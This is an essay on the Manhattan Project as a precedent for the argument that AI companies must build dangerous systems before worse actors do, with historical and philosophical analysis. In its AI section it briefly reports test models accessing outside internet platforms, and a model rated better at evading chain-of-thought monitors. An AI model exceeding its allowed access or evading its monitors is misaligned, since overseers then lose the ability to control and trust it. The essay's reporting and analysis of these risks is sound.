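# The Manhattan Project and the Argument for Building Powerful AI First

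## Background: the atomic bomb project and the AI companies

The Manhattan Project was the American-led programme, with British and Canadian partners, that built the first atomic bombs during the Second World War. It originated in 1939, when physicists who had fled Europe for the United States urged the government to support uranium research because Germany might otherwise have an atomic bomb first. Since 2015, several artificial intelligence (AI) companies have similarly defended building systems they themselves call dangerous by saying that someone worse would otherwise build them first. The build-first argument is the claim that one should build a dangerous technology because a worse actor may otherwise have it first. The Manhattan Project is its best-known historical case.

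### Fission and the chain reaction

An atom's nucleus contains protons and neutrons. The number of protons determines which element the atom is, and uranium has 92. Atoms of the same element can have different numbers of neutrons, and these variants are called isotopes. More than 99 percent of natural uranium is uranium-238, which has 146 neutrons, and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235, which has 143. Most of the bomb project's labour went into separating these two isotopes, which differ by only three neutrons.

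In December 1938 Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann, two chemists in Berlin, bombarded uranium with neutrons. The products included barium, which has only 56 protons, because the uranium nucleus had split. Lise Meitner, a former colleague of Hahn's who had escaped to Sweden, worked out the physics within weeks with her nephew Otto Frisch, who named the process fission. *The Manhattan Project*, an official history from the US Department of Energy (Gosling, 2010), explains that the products weighed less than the original nucleus and that the missing mass had turned into energy, in accordance with Einstein's E = mc².

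A single fission releases a lot of energy for one atom but almost none on a human scale. The splitting nucleus also releases neutrons, usually two, which can split more nuclei in a chain reaction. If both neutrons from every fission cause another fission, the number of fissions doubles at each step. After eighty steps it is 2⁸⁰, or about 10²⁴, roughly the number of atoms in half a kilogram of uranium. In *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb* (2022), a study of the bomb as a precedent for other technologies, the philosopher Toby Ord writes that a useful release of energy requires multiplying the energy of one fission by more than twenty orders of magnitude, which is why exponential growth was so important.

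Many neutrons never cause another fission. Some escape through the surface of the metal, and nuclei absorb others without splitting. The reaction grows only if, on average, more than one neutron from each fission causes another fission. If the average stays at exactly one, the reaction produces steady heat, as in a nuclear reactor. If it rises well above one in a compact lump of metal, the metal can explode. The smallest amount of a material that can sustain the reaction is called its critical mass.

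### Why a bomb needed heavy industry

Natural uranium does not explode because most of it is uranium-238, which splits only when a high-energy neutron strikes it. Most neutrons first lose that energy in collisions, and uranium-238 then tends to absorb them (American Institute of Physics, Physics History Network, *Nuclear Fission, 1938-1942*). Uranium-235 splits whether the neutron is fast or slow. A reactor can therefore run on natural uranium if it has a moderator, a substance such as graphite or heavy water that slows neutrons so that enough of them survive to reach the rare uranium-235 nuclei. Such a reactor is far too bulky to be a bomb. Slow neutrons are also useless in a weapon because the metal would heat up and blow itself apart before much of it had split. A bomb had to work with fast neutrons, so it needed a material made up almost entirely of nuclei that fast neutrons could keep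 splitting.

Uranium-235 was one such material. In early 1940 Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugees working in Birmingham, calculated that about five kilograms of the pure material would be a critical mass. In 1941 a British committee code-named MAUD put the figure at ten kilograms, and later that year an American committee gave a range of two to 100 kilograms. If the true figure was near the low end, an aircraft could carry the weapon.

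Even one kilogram of uranium-235 was hard to obtain. Uranium's two main isotopes are chemically identical, so no chemical reaction separates them, and their masses differ by little more than one percent, so each pass of a physical method separates them only slightly. One physical method used a mass spectrometer, which sends charged atoms through a magnetic field that bends the lighter ones further, so they land in a different place. According to Gosling, a single 1940 spectrometer would have needed 27,000 years to separate one gram. The only remedy was to use far more equipment. At Oak Ridge, Tennessee, the project built one plant full of magnetic separators and another that repeatedly forced a uranium gas through porous barriers, which lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily. Late in the war, its engineers learned to use the methods in sequence, each at the stage of enrichment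 where it worked best.

The alternative was plutonium, an element that scientists had to make. When uranium-238 absorbs a neutron, it decays in two steps into plutonium-239. Glenn Seaborg's group at Berkeley identified the new element in February 1941, and by May had shown that it was 1.7 times as likely as uranium-235 to fission with slow neutrons. A running reactor turns the useless isotope into bomb material, and because plutonium is a different element from uranium, chemists can extract it. This was cheaper than separating isotopes, but it still required several large reactors at Hanford, in Washington State, and extraction plants so radioactive that operators ran them remotely, using closed-circuit television.

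With plutonium, the difficulty came at the last stage, setting off the bomb. Designers could set off a uranium bomb by firing one piece of uranium-235 into another down a gun barrel. This was too slow for plutonium from a reactor, which contains traces of another isotope, plutonium-240, that would start the chain reaction before the pieces were fully together. The designers at Los Alamos, the project's laboratory in New Mexico, had to use precisely shaped explosive charges to crush a ball of plutonium inwards, a technique called implosion.

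The United States pursued both materials at once. The project employed a little over 125,000 people at its peak in June 1944, and Ord describes the uranium-235 effort as larger than any earlier industrial project. Although a handful of physicists could see that a bomb was possible, building one took the resources of a state or a very large industrial enterprise.

### From 1933 to the first Soviet test

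Leo Szilard (1898–1964) was a Hungarian-born physicist who left Germany when Hitler came to power in 1933. He conceived the neutron chain reaction in London that autumn and moved to the United States in 1938. He drafted the letter about uranium that Albert Einstein sent to President Franklin Roosevelt, helped Enrico Fermi build the first reactor, and in 1945 organised a petition against dropping the bomb on Japan.

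The dates below mostly follow Gosling's chronology. The day of Szilard's idea comes from the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History. The dates of the Paris papers and the German meeting of April 1939 come from Ord. The date of the patent and the day of the Soviet test come from Hargittai's biographical essay *Leo Szilard*.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 September 1933 | Szilard conceives the neutron chain reaction; he later assigns his patent on it to the British Admiralty to keep it secret |
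| December 1938 | Hahn and Strassmann discover fission in Berlin |
| March–April 1939 | Frédéric Joliot-Curie's group in Paris publishes evidence that fission releases enough neutrons for a chain reaction |
| 29 April 1939 | German officials hold a secret meeting on fission, and a war office project follows |
| 2 August 1939 | Einstein signs the letter to Roosevelt |
| 1 September 1939 | Germany invades Poland |
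| 21 October 1939 | An American government committee on uranium meets for the first time |
| July 1941 | The British MAUD report concludes that a uranium bomb is feasible |
| 7 December 1941 | Japan attacks Pearl Harbor, and the United States enters the war |
| 19 January 1942 | Roosevelt approves production of the bomb |
| August–September 1942 | The US Army establishes the Manhattan Engineer District and puts Leslie Groves in charge |
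| 2 December 1942 | Fermi's team in Chicago achieves the first self-sustaining chain reaction |
| 1944 | Alsos, an American intelligence mission, finds that the German project never got beyond the laboratory |
| 7 May 1945 | Germany surrenders |
| 16 July 1945 | Los Alamos scientists test a plutonium bomb in New Mexico |
| 6 and 9 August 1945 | The United States drops a uranium bomb on Hiroshima and a plutonium bomb on Nagasaki |
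| 14 August 1945 | Japan surrenders |
| 14 June 1946 | Bernard Baruch presents an American plan for international control of atomic energy, which fails by January 1947 in the face of Soviet opposition |
| 29 August 1949 | The Soviet Union tests its first atomic bomb |

The American effort started slowly. Its first spending, in February 1940, was $6,000, and for almost three years it remained a modest research programme under committees that doubted whether a bomb could be ready in time for the war. The MAUD report did much to change this by providing specific plans and estimating that a bomb would take about two years. Ord dates the major commitment to September 1942, when Groves took over and the project received top priority for materials. The project spent more than a hundred times as much in the next three years as in the previous three, and about $1.8 billion in total.

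The United States, Britain, Germany, the Soviet Union and Japan all had wartime atomic bomb programmes. Britain had been ahead on theory but lacked the resources to build a bomb while fighting for survival, and it sent its scientists to join the American project. Japan's effort ran short of materials. The Soviet programme had only about 20 scientists in 1943 but later grew.

### The AI companies and their systems

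A modern AI model is a computer program that gains its abilities by training on very large amounts of data, whereas older software followed rules that a programmer wrote. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, so a frontier model may be well behind a year later. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual work, and superintelligence is AI that far exceeds them at that work.

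AGI has no agreed test, and companies use the term differently. OpenAI's research pages describe it as "a system that can solve human-level problems", which is a much looser standard than matching people at nearly everything. When OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, the company itself announced the beginning of an "AGI era", according to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases Its Latest Model* (2026).

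Alignment is the work of making an AI system pursue the aims its developers intend. This is hard to guarantee because training rewards behaviour that looks right in the cases the developers thought to try, and the finished model may behave differently in other cases. Alignment is meant to prevent loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot correct.

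Some events of 2026 are relevant to that definition but don't meet it. OpenAI and its rival Anthropic reported security incidents in which test versions of their models accessed outside platforms on the internet, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026). OpenAI could still intervene, and it paused training of its most capable systems and resumed only after cutting off their internet access.

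The main American developers are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini; Meta, which owns Facebook and makes the Muse models; and xAI, Elon Musk's company, which makes Grok. The leading Chinese laboratories include DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and the AI divisions of Alibaba and Baidu. New models come out every few weeks. The Hindi newspaper report *एआई की रेस हुई तेज* (Amar Ujala, 2026) counted 12 from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta between 7 October and 18 November 2026, and 44 since the start of the year.

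Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 on 9 November. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) reports that the model scored 74.2 percent with tools in Anthropic's own tests on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of questions that specialists in many academic fields wrote to be difficult for AI. The model also ranked first on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an independent composite of several tests, ahead of Google's Gemini 4 Carbon.

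GPT-6 Cyber, an OpenAI model specialised for computer security, found 81 previously unknown high-severity flaws in the web browser Firefox during testing, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model*. Knowing about such flaws helps intruders as much as it helps the engineers who repair them, and OpenAI restricted the model to approved security customers.

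OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), assesses the model for hazardous abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, meaning the capacity to speed up the development of further AI. OpenAI rated the model High for biology and chemistry and for self-improvement, and Critical, a higher rating, for cybersecurity, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026). It was the first model rated High for self-improvement that OpenAI had released to the public. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, quotes the safety report's finding that in some tests the model was better than its predecessor at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before answering. These are OpenAI's judgements of its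 own model, though the company has little commercial reason to exaggerate the model's ability to evade monitors.

The AI companies are building something they rate as hazardous by their own measures, and several have defended doing so with arguments that resemble those made for the atomic bomb in 1939. This raises the questions of whether the companies took their reason for building AI from the bomb project, and whether the project's history supports that reason.

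## How Szilard moved from secrecy to building the bomb

From 1933 Szilard wanted to keep the chain reaction secret from Germany and to have a friendly government fund research into whether it worked, but these aims were hard to reconcile. In early 1939 he put most of his effort into secrecy. Then a French laboratory published the measurement he most wanted to hide, and by August he was drafting a letter to the American president.

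### The secret patent

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction partly because a remark annoyed him. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, who ran the Cavendish Laboratory at Cambridge, said in a speech that anyone who expected useful energy from the atom was talking moonshine. Szilard walked around Bloomsbury wondering how Rutherford might be wrong, as his biographer recounts in the Nuclear Museum's *William Lanouette's Interview* (2014). He had also read H. G. Wells's novel *The World Set Free*, in which an atomic war destroys the world's major cities, so the chain reaction immediately made him think of bombs.

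Szilard applied for a patent in 1934. Alex Wellerstein, a historian of nuclear secrecy, described its contents in the researcher Katja Grace's *Interview with Alex Wellerstein* (2014). The patent's central claim was that a chain reaction would follow if there were a nuclear process that one neutron could set off and that released more than one. Nobody in 1934 knew of such a process. Szilard expected something like artificial radioactivity, in which a neutron makes a stable atom unstable, and did not foresee that a nucleus might split in two. Wellerstein thinks the people who took Szilard for a bit of a crank were perhaps right at the time.

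Historians disagree about what Szilard wanted from the patent. Spencer Weart's *Scientists with a secret* (1976) treats it as an attempt to control the use of the idea by the only means a scientist then had. Wellerstein thinks Szilard mainly wanted attention, because security officials and technical staff would have to examine a secret military patent and might then pay for experiments. Lanouette's account fits either reading. Szilard told the head of General Electric in Britain that he had a power source that would make coal and oil obsolete, and the British Army that he had a weapon that would make warfare obsolete. Both thanked him politely. In 1936 the Admiralty accepted the patent as a military secret with the help of the Oxford physicist Frederick Lindemann, who agreed almost as a courtesy.

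By then Szilard had a broader scheme, which he proposed in a letter to Lindemann. Nuclear physicists in Britain, America and perhaps one or two other countries would share dangerous results among themselves and otherwise keep them secret. He expected people to think this premature until it was too late to act. Senior British physicists were unenthusiastic. According to Weart, they thought the chain reaction was unworkable (and it was, for the mechanisms Szilard had in mind), suspected he was after money because he took out patents, and considered secrecy alien to science.

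Szilard spent the next years looking, without success, for an element that would sustain a chain reaction and for about £2,000 to test every element. In December 1938 he wrote to the Admiralty that the idea would not work and that it need not keep his patent secret, or keep the patent at all. Lanouette dates the letter to the day Hahn and Strassmann split uranium in Berlin. When news of their result reached New York in January, Szilard telegraphed the Admiralty to ignore his letter.

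### The campaign to withhold results

The discovery of fission made secrecy more urgent and much harder. By Ord's count, only Szilard and the Soviet physicist Lev Landau had thought of a neutron chain reaction in the six years before the discovery. After it, Fermi, Frédéric Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer each arrived at the idea independently within about a week. Whether a chain reaction was possible now depended on how many neutrons a splitting uranium nucleus releases.

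Szilard took his worry to Fermi, who had just arrived at Columbia University from Italy. Fermi responded, "Nuts!" He had seen that an explosion was possible in principle, but he thought fission was unlikely to release enough neutrons. Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down the possibility, while Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions.

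On 2 February 1939 Szilard wrote to Joliot-Curie in Paris that a chain reaction might lead to bombs, which would be especially dangerous in the hands of certain governments. He added that he might send a cable if the scientists in New York agreed on any steps. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot-Curie and mentioned his own work on uranium, but not secrecy. When weeks passed without a cable, the French group assumed that Szilard had dropped the idea of secrecy, and on 18 March it reported in *Nature* that fission does release neutrons.

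The Columbia physicists had just found the same thing. They finished writing up their experiments on 15 March, the day German troops invaded what was left of Czechoslovakia, and sent the papers to the *Physical Review* the next day. Szilard and Edward Teller, another Hungarian refugee, then argued against publishing them yet. Fermi considered publication basic to scientific morality, but he agreed to accept the majority's decision and asked the journal to wait. When he learned of the French paper, he said there was no secret left to keep. Szilard replied that nobody had yet published the number of neutrons per fission, the figure that mattered. He also expected Joliot-Curie to agree to secrecy eventually, since Columbia would be reading French results while the French could not read Columbia's.

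At the end of March the group cabled a definite proposal to Paris. Laboratories would send papers to the journals as usual, to establish who had discovered what, but the journals would delay printing them. Manuscripts would circulate among cooperating laboratories in America, England, France and Denmark. The British physicists Patrick Blackett and John Cockcroft promised support, and a competing group in Washington agreed to hold back future papers. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr doubted both that a fission bomb would work and that the secret could be kept, but he went along.

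Joliot-Curie did not agree to delay publication. He first replied that the proposal was reasonable but came too late, because the American press had already reported the Washington group's results. Szilard cabled back to explain that those results concerned neutrons released some seconds after fission, which are harmless. Joliot-Curie answered that he wanted to publish now.

Weart reconstructs the French reasons from later recollections. Joliot-Curie disliked secrecy on principle. His group thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They wanted money to develop nuclear power, and that money might go to whoever published first. They also doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented agreement that, as far as they knew, only two refugees on the edge of the Columbia group were promoting. A letter from Fermi or Bohr supporting the agreement might have persuaded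 them, but they had learned from the letter Fermi did send only that they had a competitor.

The second French paper came out on 22 April and estimated that each fission releases between three and four neutrons. The true value is about 2.5, but either figure is enough for a chain reaction. In Britain, George Thomson decided to warn his government. In Germany, Georg Joos wrote to the education ministry, and Paul Harteck and Wilhelm Groth wrote to the War Office. German officials held their secret meeting on fission on 29 April.

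Weart thinks the campaign for secrecy very nearly succeeded. Even full success would only have delayed the Germans, since their chemists had discovered fission and their physicists could eventually have counted the neutrons themselves. But the experiment was difficult, and in early 1939 only groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing it, so the delay might have been useful.

### Why he turned to the government

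Once the neutron count was published, Szilard could no longer keep German scientists from seeing that a chain reaction might work. Withholding further American results could slow them down, but if a bomb was possible, the better protection was to find that out before Germany did and to have the uranium.

Szilard's actions that summer fit this reasoning. At his urging, Fermi had already tried to interest the US Navy in nuclear power for ships, without success. In July the two men argued by airmail about how to build a reactor. Fermi, who thought a chain reaction might be useful in 25 or 50 years, suggested layers of uranium and graphite, but Szilard persuaded him that lumps of uranium spaced through the graphite would work better. Once they had a plausible design, Szilard and the physicist Eugene Wigner drove out to Long Island to see Einstein, Szilard's old friend from Berlin.

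They went there planning to warn the Belgian royal family, whom Einstein knew, about the strategic value of the uranium in the Belgian Congo. They were still trying to keep uranium from Germany, not asking for an American bomb project. They decided to write to Roosevelt only after working on drafts.

In Wellerstein's view, Szilard had always wanted official British or American backing for secret research, so in 1939 his emphasis changed more than his aim.

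### What Einstein's letter asked for

Most of the *Letter from Albert Einstein to U.S. President Roosevelt* (1939) concerns energy, research and ore. Einstein wrote that a chain reaction in a large mass of uranium now seemed almost certain in the immediate future. He called bombs "conceivable – though much less certain". One bomb, carried by boat and exploded in a port, might destroy the port and some of the surrounding land, but such bombs might well be too heavy for aircraft to carry.

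He then suggested that Roosevelt appoint someone he trusted, perhaps unofficially, to keep in contact with the physicists. This person would keep government departments informed and recommend action, especially on securing uranium ore. The appointee would also speed up the experiments by finding money, "if such funds be required", from private donors, and perhaps by getting industrial laboratories to help with equipment.

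Germany appears as a threat only in the last paragraph of Einstein's letter. He wrote that he understood Germany had stopped selling uranium from the Czechoslovak mines it had taken over. He thought the reason might be that von Weizsäcker, the son of a senior German official, was attached to an institute in Berlin that was repeating some of the American uranium work. He did not write that Germany was building a bomb or had decided to build one.

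Later accounts often describe the letter as asking for more than it did. Haydn Belfield's essay *Are you really in a race?* (2022) lists it in a timeline as advocating the Manhattan Project. The Nuclear World's *The Science & Politics of Leo Szilard* describes it as warning about German nuclear weapons research and urging an American counter-effort. "Counter-effort" is defensible if it means research and a supply of ore. But Einstein did not ask for a crash programme, a factory, a weapon or even a government budget. He could hardly have asked for the project that followed, because in August 1939 physicists imagined a bomb as tons of natural uranium, and nobody had seriously considered separating out enough uranium-235.

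Alexander Sachs, an economist who knew Roosevelt, read him the letter in October. Their conversation was blunter than the letter. According to Lanouette, Roosevelt said Sachs must want to be sure the Germans didn't "blow us up", and Sachs agreed. Roosevelt then had Lyman Briggs, head of the Bureau of Standards, form the uranium committee.

### More secrecy in 1940

The committee gave Szilard little money at first and no help with secrecy. When he raised the subject again in April 1940, an admiral suggested that the scientists censor themselves.

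In February, Szilard finished a paper arguing that a reactor would probably work, and asked the *Physical Review* to hold it back. A year earlier he had asked Joliot-Curie to withhold results, but now he threatened to release his own. Einstein signed a further letter, which let the White House know that Szilard would publish the paper unless the government paid for more research. Lanouette calls this blackmail, in effect.

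Other physicists began to cooperate. Fermi and Herbert Anderson had measured how many neutrons carbon absorbs and found that graphite would make a good moderator. Fermi lost his temper when Szilard asked him not to publish the figure, but George Pegram, the senior physicist who oversaw the Columbia work, took Szilard's side. In May Louis Turner of Princeton sent Szilard a paper on what amounted to making plutonium in a reactor, and agreed to delay publishing it. By the summer Gregory Breit of the University of Wisconsin had persuaded journal editors, without any government involvement, to send papers on fission to a committee of scientists before printing them.

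The secrecy probably made Germany's work harder, but it is hard to judge by how much. German scientists measured graphite wrongly, gave up on it and relied on heavy water, of which they never had enough. Weart thinks that publishing Fermi's figure might conceivably have changed the course of the war. Ord points out that Soviet physicists published accurate graphite measurements in the *Physical Review* in 1940 and that the Germans do not seem to have noticed. They might have missed Fermi's figure too. German scientists also worked out the theory of a plutonium bomb for themselves by July 1940.

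### The Frisch–Peierls memorandum

In March 1940, Frisch and Peierls, in Birmingham, made a much fuller argument for building a bomb than Einstein had. The *Frisch-Peierls Memorandum* told the British government that a bomb of separated uranium-235 was feasible and put the critical mass at about one pound. According to Ord, the five kilograms often linked with their calculation was the size of the bomb they suggested. This bomb would be far smaller than the one Einstein had imagined, which might need a ship to carry it.

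Frisch and Peierls doubted that Britain should use the bomb. The wind would spread radioactive material, so the bomb would probably kill large numbers of civilians, which might make it "unsuitable as a weapon for use by this country". They wanted Britain to build it because of Germany. They had no information that anyone else had thought of the idea, but since the theoretical data were all in print, it was "quite conceivable" that Germany was developing the weapon. It was also quite possible that nobody there had realised what separated uranium could do, so they wanted the British to keep the memorandum secret.

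The case for starting at once held even if Germany was not ahead. If Germany had the bomb, or was going to get it, no shelter would protect people on a large scale. The best reply would be to have the same weapon as a deterrent. Separating enough uranium would take several months even in the best case, so Britain should begin making the bomb without waiting for proof of a German one, even if it never meant to attack anyone with it.

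This is strong reasoning under uncertainty. Building an unnecessary bomb would waste money, while having none when Germany had one might mean defeat. But Frisch and Peierls considered almost no reasons against building one. They did not ask what would happen to a finished bomb if Germany never made one, or whether a British project might encourage others.

They also badly underestimated the work, thinking that the cost was "certainly not prohibitive" and that a separation plant need not be big enough to attract attention. Oak Ridge alone later took about 60 percent of the American project's budget. This mistake strengthened the argument by making a British bomb look affordable and a hidden German one look likely.

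Frisch later explained why he had not dropped the matter. Ord quotes him as saying that Britain was at war, the idea was "reasonably obvious", and some German scientists were "very probably" working on it. In 1940 he and Peierls had written only that this was conceivable, but their argument did not depend on a high probability.

### The committee years and the British report

Frisch and Peierls's memorandum led to the MAUD Committee, which studied the bomb for the British government. The two men were legally enemy aliens, so officials at first kept information about the committee from them, according to the Linda Hall Library's *Rudolf Peierls*. They later joined one of its subcommittees.

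The American programme meanwhile drifted under what Ord calls a badly run committee and had spent only about $15 million by September 1942. Wellerstein says that by 1941 American scientists thought reactors were probably feasible but bombs were too difficult to justify the effort. The MAUD scientists, by contrast, thought a bomb was too much for wartime Britain but might not be very hard for the United States.

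They sent their report to Washington and heard nothing. Mark Oliphant, the Australian physicist to whom Frisch and Peierls had first taken their memorandum, flew over to find out why and learned that Briggs had filed the report away without showing it to his scientists. Oliphant took its results to Ernest Lawrence, the leading experimentalist at Berkeley, and both men pressed the case in Washington. They most needed the support of Vannevar Bush, who ran the government's wartime research. Bush took control of fission research away from the old committee, which Wellerstein calls something of a coup. By late 1942 he was asking for full production, at an estimated $400 million, with the first bombs expected around the start of 1945. The project ended up costing about five times that much, and the first bombs were ready roughly half a year later than he had estimated.

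By then Szilard was working in Chicago on the reactor he and Fermi had designed. When it first ran, on 2 December 1942, he shook Fermi's hand and said the day would go down as "a black day in the history of mankind".

### How much the scientists hastened the bomb

Katja Grace examined Szilard's record in a 2015 study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. People had cited Szilard as someone who foresaw a dangerous technology and reduced the danger, and MIRI wanted to know whether this was true. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and notes that nobody had independently checked them.

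Grace found that Szilard made three correct predictions: nuclear chain reactions could work, a bomb based on one could be thousands of times as powerful as any earlier bomb, and such weapons could matter in the conflict with Germany. His patent achieved nothing, whether he meant it to hide the idea or to interest the military. His other secrecy efforts kept many results out of print and probably slowed the German project somewhat, although that project fell far behind for unrelated reasons. The letter to Roosevelt led to the uranium committee, but the committee does not appear to have caused the later acceleration. According to MIRI's summary, the secrecy effort largely ended with Joliot-Curie's refusal, but this understates the effort, since the graphite figure and Turner's paper both came a year later.

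Wellerstein doubts that the date of the bomb would have changed much if Szilard and Einstein had never written their letter, because the Naval Research Laboratory was already looking into fission and a similar committee would have appeared. He admits that this is speculative and that his interpretation is stronger than most historians'. Einstein regretted the letter after the war, saying he "would have done nothing" had he known that Germany would fail to build a bomb. If Wellerstein is right, doing nothing would probably have made little difference to when the bomb was built.

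Belfield thinks the scientists' advocacy and participation brought nuclear weapons forward by perhaps a decade. He calls the Manhattan Project a sprint, a crash programme that spends heavily to get a technology years sooner, and notes that it took 0.4 percent of American national income in its peak year. He assumes that the United States would not have sprinted if many scientists had not argued for it and volunteered, and that a peacetime government would have found the cost hard to justify. The Soviet Union caught up within four years of the war only because it had spied on the American project so successfully. Belfield suggests that without the sprint, the bomb might have arrived in the mid-1950s, after Stalin's death, when the prospects for international control might have been better.

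Wellerstein's doubts about the letter do not refute Belfield's claim, which covers every scientist who lobbied for the bomb or joined the project. The British work also reached Washington through scientists, first Frisch and Peierls, then Oliphant, then Lawrence. Fear of Germany motivated Frisch and Peierls as much as it did Szilard. The scientists' advocacy as a whole could have been decisive even if the letter was unnecessary.

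The figure of a decade is much less well supported. Belfield gives no calculation for it, and it depends on every large state also holding back after 1945. Britain had already concluded that a bomb would work, and the quarrel between Washington and Moscow would have given both a new reason to build one. But a short delay during the war could have grown into a long one. The first test came less than a month before Japan surrendered. If Oliphant had stayed at home and the major commitment had come a year later, the war might well have ended with the plants unfinished, and Congress would have had to decide in peacetime whether to keep paying for them.

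## The argument for building first and its premises

Szilard, Frisch and Peierls all thought the Allies should work on the bomb because Germany might get it, but none of them wrote the reasoning out in full. The conclusion follows only if six things are true:

1. The technology is possible and will come.
2. A worse actor may get it first.
3. That would be far worse than our having it.
4. Our building it prevents this or offsets it.
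5. Our effort adds less danger than it removes.
6. We can stop or change course if the reason lapses.

The "we" in the argument may be a scientist, a company or a state, and a premise can be true of one and false of another. For example, the American government could affect which country had the bomb first, but a junior physicist who joined Los Alamos in 1944 almost certainly could not.

The physicists of 1939 and 1940 thought hard about the first four premises and very little about the last two.

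### Whether the technology will come anyway

The first premise is that the technology is possible and that someone will build it. James Chadwick, who later led the British mission to the Manhattan Project, came to believe both in the spring of 1941. He recalled in 1969 that he had realised a bomb was inevitable, because everybody would think of the same ideas before long and some country would act on them. He started taking sleeping pills and was still taking them when he recalled this. In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) quotes the recollection from Richard Rhodes's history of the bomb, which Tallarita searched for the scientists' reasons for building something so dangerous. He lists inevitability separately from fear of the enemy, and writes that it is pointless to ask whether one should build the bomb if it is bound to exist.

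Even if someone was certain to build an atomic bomb eventually, the decision to build one during the war still mattered, because it was not yet settled when the bomb would come or who would have it first. Several physicists thought of the chain reaction within about a week of hearing about fission, so the idea was probably unstoppable by then, but only one country built the factories needed to make a bomb during the war. *Reflections on making the atomic bomb*, an essay on the web forum LessWrong, suggests that without the Manhattan Project the bomb would have come several years later and probably in several countries at once. The essay leaves open whether that would have been better.

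The build-first argument requires only a real chance that a rival will succeed, not that success is inevitable. Some AI developers have assumed inevitability, but Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, questioned that assumption in November 2026. According to Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow*, Wang wrote that superintelligence "is arriving" but urged the industry to rethink the assumption that it is inevitable and that the only question is how to develop it safely. The two statements are consistent if the first describes where the industry is heading and the second means that it could still change direction. Meta is among the builders, so Wang had little to gain by questioning a common excuse for building.

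### Four arguments that resemble it

The replaceability argument holds that abstaining from building a technology changes nothing, because someone else will build it anyway. Tony Blair used it in July 2002, when he said that if Britain closed its defence industry, someone else would supply the same arms. Butterflies and Wheels' *If I don’t do it somebody else will* gives the reasoning that there is no point in criticising an act for a consequence that would happen without it.

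People often combine the build-first argument with the argument that abstaining changes nothing. Taken literally, the two conflict, because if abstaining changes nothing, then building cannot keep a worse actor from being first. They are compatible only if the builder can affect who gets the technology first but not whether it exists.

In *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2013), the philosopher William MacAskill gives a rule that covers both cases. The difference a worker makes is the effect of her work minus the effect her replacement would have had. If a charity worker saves ten lives a week and her replacement would have saved nine, she makes a difference of one life a week. The rule also applies to harmful work, so an engineer who joins a petrochemical company makes nobody worse off if her replacement would have caused the same emissions. On this view, the build-first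 argument applies when the replacement would be much worse.

MacAskill's reasoning assumes that there are more applicants than jobs. That was not true of nuclear physics in early 1939, when only groups in Paris and at Columbia were doing the experiment that counted neutrons. If Fermi had refused, Columbia could not easily have replaced him. By 1944, most of the project's workers were far easier to replace.

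Even an easily replaced worker may change something by refusing. Todd (2012), in *Which ethical careers make a difference?*, points out that the replacement may leave another job empty, which someone else may then leave their own job to fill. Suppose a physicist had turned down Los Alamos and the project had hired someone from a radar laboratory instead. The bomb might have been finished on the same day, but the radar work would have lost a physicist. Todd calls this the Iteration Effect. Comparing a worker only with their direct replacement can therefore misjudge the effect of refusing.

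A country can use a weapon as a counter-threat, to deter a rival from using the same weapon, even if the rival built it first. The country only has to survive long enough to build its own. Frisch and Peierls made this deterrence argument for a British bomb, and people now make it for military AI. Schwarz (2025), in *On the new demise of ethics*, describes a panel whose members seemed to suggest that responsible powers must acquire AI weapons to deter irresponsible ones from using them. The panellists added that responsible powers would, if necessary, use the weapons responsibly. This changes the argument, because a promise of precise and humane use makes it easier to accept firing a weapon that a country relying on deterrence hopes never to fire.

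A decisive advantage is a lead large enough to let its holder overpower or coerce every rival. A state may seek one even if it doesn't fear that anybody worse will get the technology. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) set out two conditions under which superintelligence would provide such a lead. Military capability would have to jump very quickly, because other states could keep up with gradual progress. The new system would also have to destroy a nuclear power's ability to retaliate. They doubt that AGI would give its first developer the same advantage, since the benefits might come from spreading it through the economy, which a country can do without having invented it.

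Others argue that one has to build to have influence. Belfield warned against a version of this argument in the comments on his essay *Are you really in a race?*. He imagined scientists deciding that they could not prevent a crash programme and might as well join it and become loud advocates, for some chance of shaping it. He replied that such programmes depend on scientists, who can also influence them by leaving or threatening to leave. His example is the 1949 decision to develop the hydrogen bomb, which Oppenheimer, Fermi and other leading physicists opposed. The government overruled them, and they kept working on the programme. Their experience is a warning to employees who count on influence from inside, but it is weaker evidence about a company's owners, who make more of the decisions.

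The table gives an invented case for each argument. An argument "holds" here if building would achieve what its supporters promise, whether or not that is a good goal.

| Argument that holds | Case | Why the others fail |
|---|---|---|
| Build-first | A company builds a model that finds software flaws, so that it can repair them before criminals have a similar model | Nobody else would do the work; criminals do not fear retaliation; the company gains neither power over rivals nor a say in the law |
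| Replaceability | A technician takes a job at a shell factory that a hundred equally careful people applied for | Hiring the technician does not change who has shells first, who deters or dominates whom, or how anyone uses the shells |
| Counter-threat | A state builds the bomb after its enemy already has one | It is too late to be first; nobody else would build a bomb for this state; neither side can dominate; no talks are under way that it could influence |
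| Decisive advantage | A state builds a weapon to coerce its neighbours, none of which could build one | There is no worse actor to beat, no replacement builder and no similar weapon to deter; the state has no interest in shaping shared rules |
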